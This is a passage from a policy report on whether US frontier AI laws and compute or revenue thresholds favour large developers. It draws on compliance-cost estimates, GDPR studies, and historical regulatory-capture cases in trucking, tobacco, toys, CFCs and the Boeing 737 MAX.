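The exemption helps the smallest firm but not one just above the $500 million revenue threshold. A developer that grows from $490 million to $510 million spends all of the added $20 million on compliance. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs about $600 million in revenue before it is better off than it was at $500 million. Some firms would limit their growth or sell themselves to a larger company that already complies. An incumbent might therefore be content with an exemption for start-ups, since the burden falls on the few that have grown enough to threaten it. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in duties over several years after a firm crosses the threshold.

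Among American firms in general, the compliance burden is also heaviest for medium-sized firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used data on the occupations in each workplace and the tasks those occupations involve to estimate the share of a firm's wages that pays for compliance with government rules. The average share between 2002 and 2014 was between 1.34% and 3.33%. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share rises with firm size and then falls. At firms with around 500 employees, it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms. According to *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, a summary of the research in The Regulatory Review, medium-sized firms bore 18% more than large ones. If the smallest firms spent 2% of their wages on compliance, medium-sized firms would spend about 2.9% and large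 ones about 2.5%.

The researchers attribute the fall from medium to large firms partly to fixed costs. They also point to uneven enforcement and to tiered rules, which treat firms differently according to size. Their measure counts only wages, so it misses consultants, delays, and firms that never started because compliance looked too expensive. It also averages over every kind of regulation, most of it unrelated to AI. Even so, it is good evidence against the common claim that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most, since in the United States the burden seems to be heaviest for firms that have outgrown their exemptions.

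### What AI rules are likely to cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The non-profit was arguing for stricter rules. It costed a European Parliament draft, not the final Act, and chose that draft because it was the most demanding version still under negotiation. For each model, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend at least three months on internal tests. It then added the costs of outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

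These items add up to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. The Future Society estimated the total investment needed to build the two models at €61 million and €2 billion, so compliance came to 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07% in the larger. It called these costs negligible, which seems fair. But compliance behaves much like a fixed cost, since it less than doubles between the two models while the investment rises 33-fold.

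The percentages for small developers are probably too low. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, based on half of OpenAI's 2022 wage bill. A start-up with a €5 million payroll that bought the same hardware for a 10²⁴ model would invest about €24 million, and the same compliance bill would be 3.4% of that. The Future Society also assumed that developers buy their chips. A firm that rented them would spend less on the model, so compliance would be a larger percentage of its investment.

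Published figures are higher for AI systems more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the EU's AI Act, cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. An extra €400,000 would hardly matter to a company that trains frontier models, but it is a fifth of the budget for a €2 million project.

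In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden that companies with very large models or computing clusters should report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups objected that the figure was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the top of that range is less than 1% of revenue for a firm with $100 million in revenue. Rinehart asked three chatbots to answer as compliance officers, and they estimated that the first year's work would take between 280 and 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no records of a real firm's compliance work. The official figures are not much more reliable, though. Rinehart notes that a federal audit found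 one agency estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

There appears to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act will cost developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimates the state's own costs, such as enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, update it each year, and send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. If this work took ten people who cost $400,000 a year each, it would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue for a developer that had just passed $500 million.

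All of these sums are small beside the cost of training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the cost of developing a leading model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and gave this as one reason so few companies dominate the market. A firm that can raise that much can raise another million or two for documentation. The real estimates are also well below the invented $20 million. At The Future Society's highest figure, a firm with $100 million in revenue that released one model a year would spend less than 2% of its revenue on compliance, not 20%.

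So paperwork alone is a poor way to keep a serious competitor out of frontier development, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees argued. That argument doesn't apply to rules that can stop a release. The Future Society included the cost of a second outside evaluation after a failed first one, but not the sales a developer would lose while waiting. None of these estimates covers a duty that a firm cannot meet however much it spends.

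### Evidence from European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, is the best-studied recent case of a technology rule that affected competition. It restricts how firms use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. The researchers visited each site with software that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which outside companies the site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

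One week after the law took effect, the average site had cut the number of vendors it used by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors and drop smaller ones. When a site dropped one of two advertising vendors and one of the two was Google's advertising platform, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares. Four firms with 25% each would score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, roughly equivalent to going from 68 equal-sized vendors to 58. In advertising alone, it rose by 25%.

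By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret. The law also affected how websites outside Europe behaved, so the study had no control group and the researchers could only compare figures from before and after the law took effect. They trust the first week's figures most, since other changes had little time to affect them. European regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and some sites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law.

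Small vendors suffered mainly because customers dropped them, not because they could not afford to comply. The customers may have thought a familiar name carried less legal risk. The same could happen in AI if hospitals or banks that fear liability buy models from one of the three best-known developers even when a smaller one meets every requirement.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported a far larger effect. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry overall, so the missing newcomers were not all obscure.

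Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard, and it then removed apps whose developers had not updated them. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, whose apps were subject to the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps afterwards, much as it had before. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policy changes because of their timing, but the Oxford researchers say they missed this one.

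The critics are probably right that a third is much too high, but some effect is still likely. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. A purge by Google cannot explain those answers, although developers who dislike a law may blame it for apps that were failing anyway.

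The GDPR covers any firm that processes Europeans' personal data, including a developer working alone, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only companies that train the largest models. The European evidence is therefore a better guide to broad rules on AI use, such as California's new privacy requirements for automated decisions, which could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses.

### When rules help newcomers

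Regulation can also make it easier to enter a market. Business customers care about safety because they bear some of the losses when an AI model goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the AI supply chain and finds that this gives developers a reason to invest in safety, since they can charge more for access to a safer model. But customers have to believe that the model is safer. A well-known developer can rely on its reputation, while a start-up with an equally safe model has little evidence to offer them. A credible public test would let the start-up demonstrate its model's safety. The paper does not establish this, because it leaves differences between firms to later work, but the reasoning is sound where buyers trust the test and small firms can afford it.

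*Safety vs. Performance* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which large companies face more pressure to meet safety constraints than newcomers do, because newcomers can commit more violations before their reputation suffers. Newcomers can therefore put more effort into performance, which lowers the barrier to entry but leads to a race to the bottom on safety. A legislature that exempts small developers makes much the same trade-off, and whether that is wise depends on how much harm a small developer's model could do.

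Companies often argue that one national law would spare small firms the cost of following many state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident while New York gives them 72 hours, and that penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million in New York, compared with $1 million in California. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If three states each required $1 million of separate paperwork a year, a single law would save $2 million. That is 2% of revenue for a firm earning $100 million and about 0.003% for Anthropic.

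New York's and California's rules for frontier developers already overlap heavily. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that both states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's deadline too, and New York's regulator can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of some of the state's reporting duties. Firms that earn $100 million, which would benefit most from a single law, fall below the $500 million threshold anyway. The argument for a single law is stronger where state laws reach ordinary businesses, because a small firm with customers in several states might have to do the same assessment several times. How much protection the public keeps depends on the federal law, since Congress could remove only the duplicated paperwork or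 remove the duties as well.

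## What happened when other industries helped write their own rules?

The first American laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured who gained from them. Companies in trucking, tobacco, toys, refrigerant chemicals and aviation helped shape their industries' rules long enough ago that the results are fairly clear.

### Trucking

American railways began to lose short-distance freight to trucks in the 1920s and turned to state governments for help. An article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, attributes state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931 mainly to railway pressure and lawsuits. For no obvious road-safety reason, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

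Stigler used the weight limits of the early 1930s to test his theory. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farms owned them, because farmers were a powerful lobby. He expected the same where railways carried freight over long distances, because trucks competed poorly on long routes and the railways had less reason to object. He also included the quality of the roads, since the public would worry less about damage to good ones. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, his estimate was:

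weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads

The weight limit is in thousands of pounds, farm trucks are counted per 1,000 farm workers, the rail haul is the average in miles, and road quality is the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. A state with an average rail haul 100 miles longer than that of an otherwise identical state would allow about 2,900 pounds more. The three factors explained half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they explained only a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although Stigler described all three factors as significant.

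The pattern has a more innocent explanation, which Carrigan and Coglianese take from Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls because their towns are far apart, and a heavy truck on an empty road endangers fewer people. A legislature might therefore have set the same limits without any railway lobbying. The Texas and Louisiana rule is better evidence of railway influence than the regression, because the number of stations a truck serves doesn't affect how much it damages a road.

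The railways did not always keep the limits they had won. Time magazine described a league of shippers and truckers that fought one 7,000-pound limit by bailing out arrested drivers and paying for their lawyers. At one point it had 2,000 men out on bond. The league lost in court, but the legislature then raised the limit to as much as 24,000 pounds.

The federal rules that followed did more harm, and the evidence of that harm is much stronger. The economist Thomas Gale Moore recounts in an Econlib article how Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935, after lobbying by state regulators, the commission itself and, above all, the railways. Firms already in business could get a certificate by documenting their past service. A newcomer had to obtain a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", which was almost impossible from 1940 to 1980 if any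 existing carrier objected. Carriers also had to file their prices 30 days in advance, and competitors could protest them. By the 1970s, the right to carry certain goods on certain routes sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Economists could estimate the cost to customers because the rules exempted some goods. Shipping cooked poultry, which the commission regulated, cost nearly 50% more than shipping fresh poultry, which was exempt. After the commission began to loosen its controls, the price of shipping a full truckload fell by about 25% in real terms between 1977 and 1982. The recessions of the early 1980s probably account for some of that fall, but they cannot explain the gap between cooked and fresh poultry. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled in the decade after Congress passed a deregulation law in 1980. A study by the FTC, the US competition regulator, cites an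 estimate that deregulating railways and interstate trucking together was worth over $16 billion a year to consumers, in 1988 dollars.

*The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) found that announcements of deregulation cut trucking firms' expected profits by between 8% and 19% of the firms' total value. Investors evidently believed that regulation had been producing monopoly profits for the owners. Unionised drivers had also gained from regulation. Moore estimates that before deregulation they earned about 50% more than comparable workers in other industries.

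The railways lobbied hardest for the 1935 law, but established truckers benefited from it. The trucking industry had opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s, and by 1980 its trade association was fighting to keep it. Knowing who had lobbied for the law would not have been enough to predict who would later defend it. The law's defenders lost partly because Presidents Ford and Carter had appointed commissioners who favoured competition and were already loosening the rules.

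### Cigarettes

In the late 1990s, Philip Morris and other cigarette makers fought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over its claim to regulate tobacco, and in 2000 they won in the Supreme Court. That same year Philip Morris, the largest of them, began seeking FDA regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains that the company objected to being regulated under existing law, which required drugs and medical devices to be safe and effective. No cigarette is, so the FDA would have had to ban them. Philip Morris wanted a new law that treated cigarettes as a separate category and left adults free to smoke.

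The company also had conditions. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), an article on an earlier version of the law, reports that when a draft in 2000 removed a protection against damages claims under state law, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill like it. The company criticised two early bills in public while gathering support for them in private, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms to Congress. According to UCSF (2005), the University of California campus where researchers studied the company's internal papers, it also ran polls that contrasted two extremes to make it look as if the public agreed with it. Outsiders know all this mainly because lawsuits forced the industry to release its documents, and few accusations of capture have such good evidence of intent.

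Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The act gave the FDA authority over the contents and marketing of cigarettes, banned many flavourings, and required large pictorial warnings on packets. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) list these strengths alongside provisions that benefit the industry. The FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. The flavouring ban does not cover menthol, which is in about 70% of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans. Products on sale by February 15, 2007 are exempt from the approval required for new ones.

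Philip Morris had about half of the American market, and the other large cigarette companies opposed the bill because they feared it would strengthen that position. Their reasoning was sound, since small brands need advertising to take customers from large ones, and limits on advertising tend to preserve the existing ranking. The approval rule has a similar effect because it delays new products but doesn't affect Marlboro. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that it could strengthen Philip Morris. Two months after the bill passed, R.J. Reynolds and several other companies challenged the marketing rules in court. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* points out that Philip Morris did not join them.

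The complaint about market shares is harder to confirm. Zacks' *Can Altria's Marlboro Brand Power Sustain Its Market Share?* reports that Marlboro, Philip Morris's main brand, still had 40.5% of the American cigarette market in 2025. That fits the rivals' prediction, but a brand so far ahead might have kept its lead without help from Congress.

Whether the public gained from the 2009 law depends on what would otherwise have passed. Glantz and colleagues think health campaigners settled for too little, as they had in earlier compromises. In 1965 the industry accepted warning labels in return for Congress stopping states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. The labels also gave the companies a defence against smokers' lawsuits. A similar compromise in 1970 took cigarette advertisements off television and radio, but it also freed broadcasters from having to carry free anti-smoking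 messages, which had been affecting viewers more than the advertisements had. Campaigners negotiated the basic terms of the 2009 law when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election. Glantz and colleagues cite the ban on smoking in aircraft, which Congress passed over the industry's vehement opposition, as proof that campaigners can win without a deal.

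This comparison is not very persuasive, because smoke-free flights threatened cigarette companies far less than federal control of their product. A tougher bill might well have failed. The 2009 law also gave states back the power over advertising that Congress had taken away in 1965. It looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since the public probably still gained from the law, although delays have reduced the gain. A federal appeals court struck down the first set of pictorial warnings in 2012, and cigarette makers were still suing to delay the replacements in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

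### Toys

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled many toys made in China because their paint contained lead. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which cut the lead permitted in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and required laboratory tests of children's products before sale. The toy industry's trade association had called for mandatory testing because parents had lost confidence in toys of every brand.

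An independent laboratory generally had to do the tests, but the act let the Consumer Product Safety Commission accept a manufacturer's own laboratory if the company protected the laboratory's staff from management pressure. Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, applied, and the commission approved its laboratories in 2009. Mattel could then test its own toys, while a family business that made wooden trains had to pay an independent laboratory.

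Testing is also a fixed cost for each design. If a set of tests costs $1,000, it adds a tenth of a cent to each toy in a run of a million and $10 to each toy in a run of 100. Small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign against the burden, and the commission postponed many of the testing requirements. In 2011 Congress relaxed some of them for firms with no more than $1 million in annual revenue, but only for products they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer.

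Mattel clearly benefited from the laboratory clause. The burden on small makers is weaker evidence of capture, because legislators reacting to a scandal about mass-produced imports could easily have overlooked people who make toys at home. The toy law looks more like a mistake Andrei Shleifer describes in the collection edited by Lancieri and colleagues. In his example, European Union officials buying COVID-19 vaccines bargained for a low price and gave too little weight to the harm from delay.

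Children benefited from the stricter limits, which applied to every toy regardless of who had tested it. Letting Mattel test its own toys was also less dangerous than it sounds, because lead is cheap to measure and the commission, a retailer or a consumer group could buy a toy and check the company's result.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for more than a decade before endorsing international limits in 1986. The following year governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their production by the end of the century. In 1988, after a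 scientific review led by NASA found that ozone was already declining, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont had a commercial reason to change sides. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes were harder to develop and would sell for more, which favoured a company with a large research budget. But few customers would pay extra for a substitute while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed a rule to create the market. This resembles the situation Salop and Scheffman described, where a firm gains from regulation because its price rises by more than its costs.

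Historians disagree about how much this prospect influenced DuPont. In 1986 the company had not finished developing the substitutes, and it also faced the possibility that the United States would act alone. American limits would have shifted business to European producers, whereas a treaty would bind them too. DuPont could have had all of these motives, and the effect on the ozone layer did not depend on which was strongest.

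The public benefited greatly from the limits on CFCs. Countries have almost entirely stopped making them, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about the middle of this century. Some of the substitutes the industry chose, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. But if legislators had rejected limits on CFCs in 1987 because DuPont stood to profit from them, the damage would have far outweighed any profit DuPont could have made.

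### The 737 MAX

Some AI developers have proposed aviation as a model for regulating their own industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has let some employees of the manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees worked in a special unit, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. Manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more, and in October 2018 Congress passed a law to encourage this.

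Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single faulty sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Many pilots had not known the program existed.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had strong reasons to make the MAX seem as similar as possible to older 737s, so that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if such training was needed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the FAA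 did not. In a 2016 survey of employees in this role, 39% reported undue pressure.

Part of this was deception rather than capture, since even an honest regulator can be lied to. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. But the committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, which fits rule-weakening capture much better. Boeing gained only briefly, because the United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost the company about $20 billion.

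Commercial flying became far safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, so the crashes do not show that delegation always fails. They do show that it offers little protection when the employer can punish its own inspectors and the regulator depends on those inspectors to learn of problems.

### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

| Case | Who held the expertise | Could outsiders measure the hazard? | Who had a say | Who checked |
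|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking | Carriers and the commission | Road damage, yes; "excessive" competition, no | Railways and established truckers; newcomers usually lost | The commission itself, with economists as outside critics |
| Cigarettes | Largely the companies | The harm of smoking, yes; the effect of changing a cigarette, hardly | Philip Morris and health groups; rivals objected | The FDA, slowed by lawsuits |
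| Toys | Many laboratories | Yes, cheaply | Large makers first, small makers later | Outside laboratories, Mattel's own, and the commission |
| Ozone | Companies on substitutes, public scientists on the atmosphere | Yes | Governments, campaigners and competing producers | Public scientists |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Only with Boeing's data and simulators | Boeing and airlines; many pilots were unaware of MCAS | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |

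Who studies the hazard matters more than a company's motives, which do not predict the outcome. DuPont wanted to make money as much as Philip Morris did, but its expertise covered the remedy, while outside scientists studied the hazard. DuPont could influence how quickly the world gave up CFCs and what replaced them, but it had no control over the measurements of ozone above Antarctica. Boeing knew more than anyone else about both the aircraft and its dangers, and could keep the worst result to itself.

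Cigarettes fall between the two. Carpenter (ProMarket, 2021) cites the abundant evidence of tobacco's harms as an example of what can define the public interest independently of lobbying. But in 2009 scientists knew very little about which ingredients caused which diseases, so it would be hard to refute a company's claim to have made a safer cigarette. Philip Morris had already seen an opportunity in such gaps. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* quotes a 1999 internal presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on these unanswered questions. The FDA would also have to build a tobacco centre from scratch, and its commissioner had warned Congress that hiring the experts would be the hardest part.

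Congress gave tobacco manufacturers and growers three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee for tobacco. Glantz and colleagues objected because the industry had held seats on a similar group before, a working group on smoking that the National Cancer Institute set up in 1968. A federal judge later found that the companies had used the group to track what the government was doing, and had tried to neutralise its research on the health effects of cigarettes.

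Giving rivals a say helped in some of the cases. Small toy makers got a bad rule improved within three years, though would-be truckers objected for forty years and mostly lost. But rivals' interests can differ from the public's. R.J. Reynolds was right that the tobacco law favoured Philip Morris, but it wanted to fix this by weakening controls on cigarette marketing. Shippers, who paid higher prices because of the trucking rules, had more in common with the public than the railways or truckers did, and they were part of the coalition that got those rules changed.

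Independent checking seems to matter most when the hazard is hard to see. Mattel could safely test its own toys because anyone could repeat the test, but nobody outside Boeing could repeat the 2012 simulator session. Five famous cases cannot establish that this is generally true, and each has other explanations. Aircraft software, for instance, is more complicated than toy paint and might have gone wrong under any inspector.

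### How AI compares

Frontier AI most resembles the 737 MAX case in that the expertise lies within the company. A regulator that relies on a developer's own employees to report what internal tests found and which results worried them takes the same risk that the FAA took with Boeing. Once a developer releases a model, researchers anywhere can test it and publish what they find, which is an advantage the FAA lacked. But they cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, or a new model before its release, when a safety rule would do the most good.

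AI hazards are much harder to measure than lead. A test like Halden's can show whether a model helps an amateur with a particular biological task, but no measure like parts per million exists for the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Developers also know a lot about running and interpreting the tests, so they influence what counts as dangerous as well as what to do about it. In this respect, regulating AI is more like judging safer cigarettes than protecting the ozone layer. Legislators should therefore be more careful with a developer's offer to help define a test than with its advice on how long the test would take.

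Trucking was also easier to study than AI will be. Because the commission regulated some goods and not others, economists could compare prices and estimate the damage. AI developers sell the same models nationwide, so comparing states with and without a frontier law would reveal little about its effect on prices or entry. If such a law kept competitors out, the evidence might take many years to appear, and by then the firms it protected would have strong reason to defend the law.

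Philip Morris could expect to benefit from a freeze on market shares because its lead was large and stable. AI developers overtake one another often enough that a company asking for a freeze today may be behind when the law takes effect. Seeking a freeze is therefore riskier for any single AI developer, though several leading developers could still gain together at the expense of smaller ones.

Mistakes may also be harder to reverse. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and toy companies can recall toys, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. That strengthens the case for checking such a model before release. It also gives developers that sell access only through their own servers a commercial interest in exaggerating the danger of open-weight models, and the public has no measurement as clear as the one for ozone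 to check those claims against.

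## Whom do compute thresholds burden?

A frontier AI law can shut out only the competitors it covers, so its effect on competition depends heavily on where legislators set the compute threshold. A tenfold change in the threshold can bring in a well-funded start-up or exempt all but a few very large companies.

### From operations to dollars

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

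training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs

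6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is just above 10²⁶, the threshold in American frontier AI laws. The price of that much computation depends on how fast the chips are, how much of their top speed the developer can use, and what they cost to rent. The table shows this price for two Nvidia chips. The utilisation and rents are round assumptions, since large buyers negotiate their own prices.

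| Chip and precision | Top speed (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | $2.50 | $174 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | $4.00 | $123 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | $4.00 | $62 million |

In the first row, training takes 69 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. These figures cover only the final training run, not staff, data, experiments or failed attempts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs a tenth as much, between $6 million and $17 million, which many AI start-ups could pay from one funding round.

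### The thresholds in laws and bills

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in American bills to that order. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

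California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the cost test and added a revenue test. The enacted text, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

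A smaller frontier developer is exempt from the safety framework requirement but must still report serious incidents. Its transparency report needs little more than a contact address and the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act covered models above 10²⁶ operations whose computation cost more than $100 million, and some cheaper models derived from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's compute and revenue tests. Its clause on fines applies only to large frontier developers, so the state cannot fine a smaller developer under it for failing to publish its short report.

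Congress has considered two versions of a federal rule, both with Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan as lead sponsors. Their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 also set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the state laws, it fully exempted developers with $50 million or less in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

The bill they introduced in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), kept the compute threshold but measured companies by both revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. A federally licensed evaluator would also judge whether very large developers' precautions are adequate. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

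| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | None |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10²⁶, and training cost above $100 million | None |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 (draft) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
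| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: large developers | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developers | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

### Who asked for these numbers?

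The texts of these laws and bills do not record who first suggested 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The history of the revenue test is better documented, mostly in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written days before the final vote, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". One of them raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

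The analysis does not show which groups wanted which changes. The only opposition letter it quotes at length came from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which objected to any revenue test. They argued that the bill should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek could build models as dangerous as anyone's.

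Trade associations with some very large members were asking the state to regulate small developers too, which, taken literally, is a request to raise barriers to entry. But complaining that a bill covers the wrong companies is an old way to oppose it, and the same letter asked for lower fines and 60 days to correct a violation. The groups had also used the same argument against SB 1047.

After his veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts, led by academics and the head of a think tank, to advise on frontier models. Like the letter, their report cautioned against thresholds based on company size and used DeepSeek as its example. The letter is therefore poor evidence that anyone wanted to burden small firms.

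The higher revenue threshold directly benefited developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Google and OpenAI were above both figures, so if either lobbied for the change, it was helping companies that hoped to catch up with it.

Anthropic also came to support a higher revenue threshold. In July 2025 it proposed transparency rules for companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Two months later it endorsed SB 53, which had a revenue threshold five times as high. It praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies, which a developer trying to burden its smaller rivals would have objected to.

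The company's latest proposal is harder to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) kept the $500 million revenue threshold but counted only revenue from AI, and it lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵. A start-up that trained a model at that level would still be exempt unless it also met the revenue or spending test. The lower threshold would mainly affect rich companies whose models are smaller than the leaders', and some of the leaders' own cheaper models.

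The stakes of crossing a threshold are also higher than in 2025. SB 53 requires a company that crosses one to publish documents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls for outside testing of every model above the threshold and for government power to block releases, so a company could lose a product.

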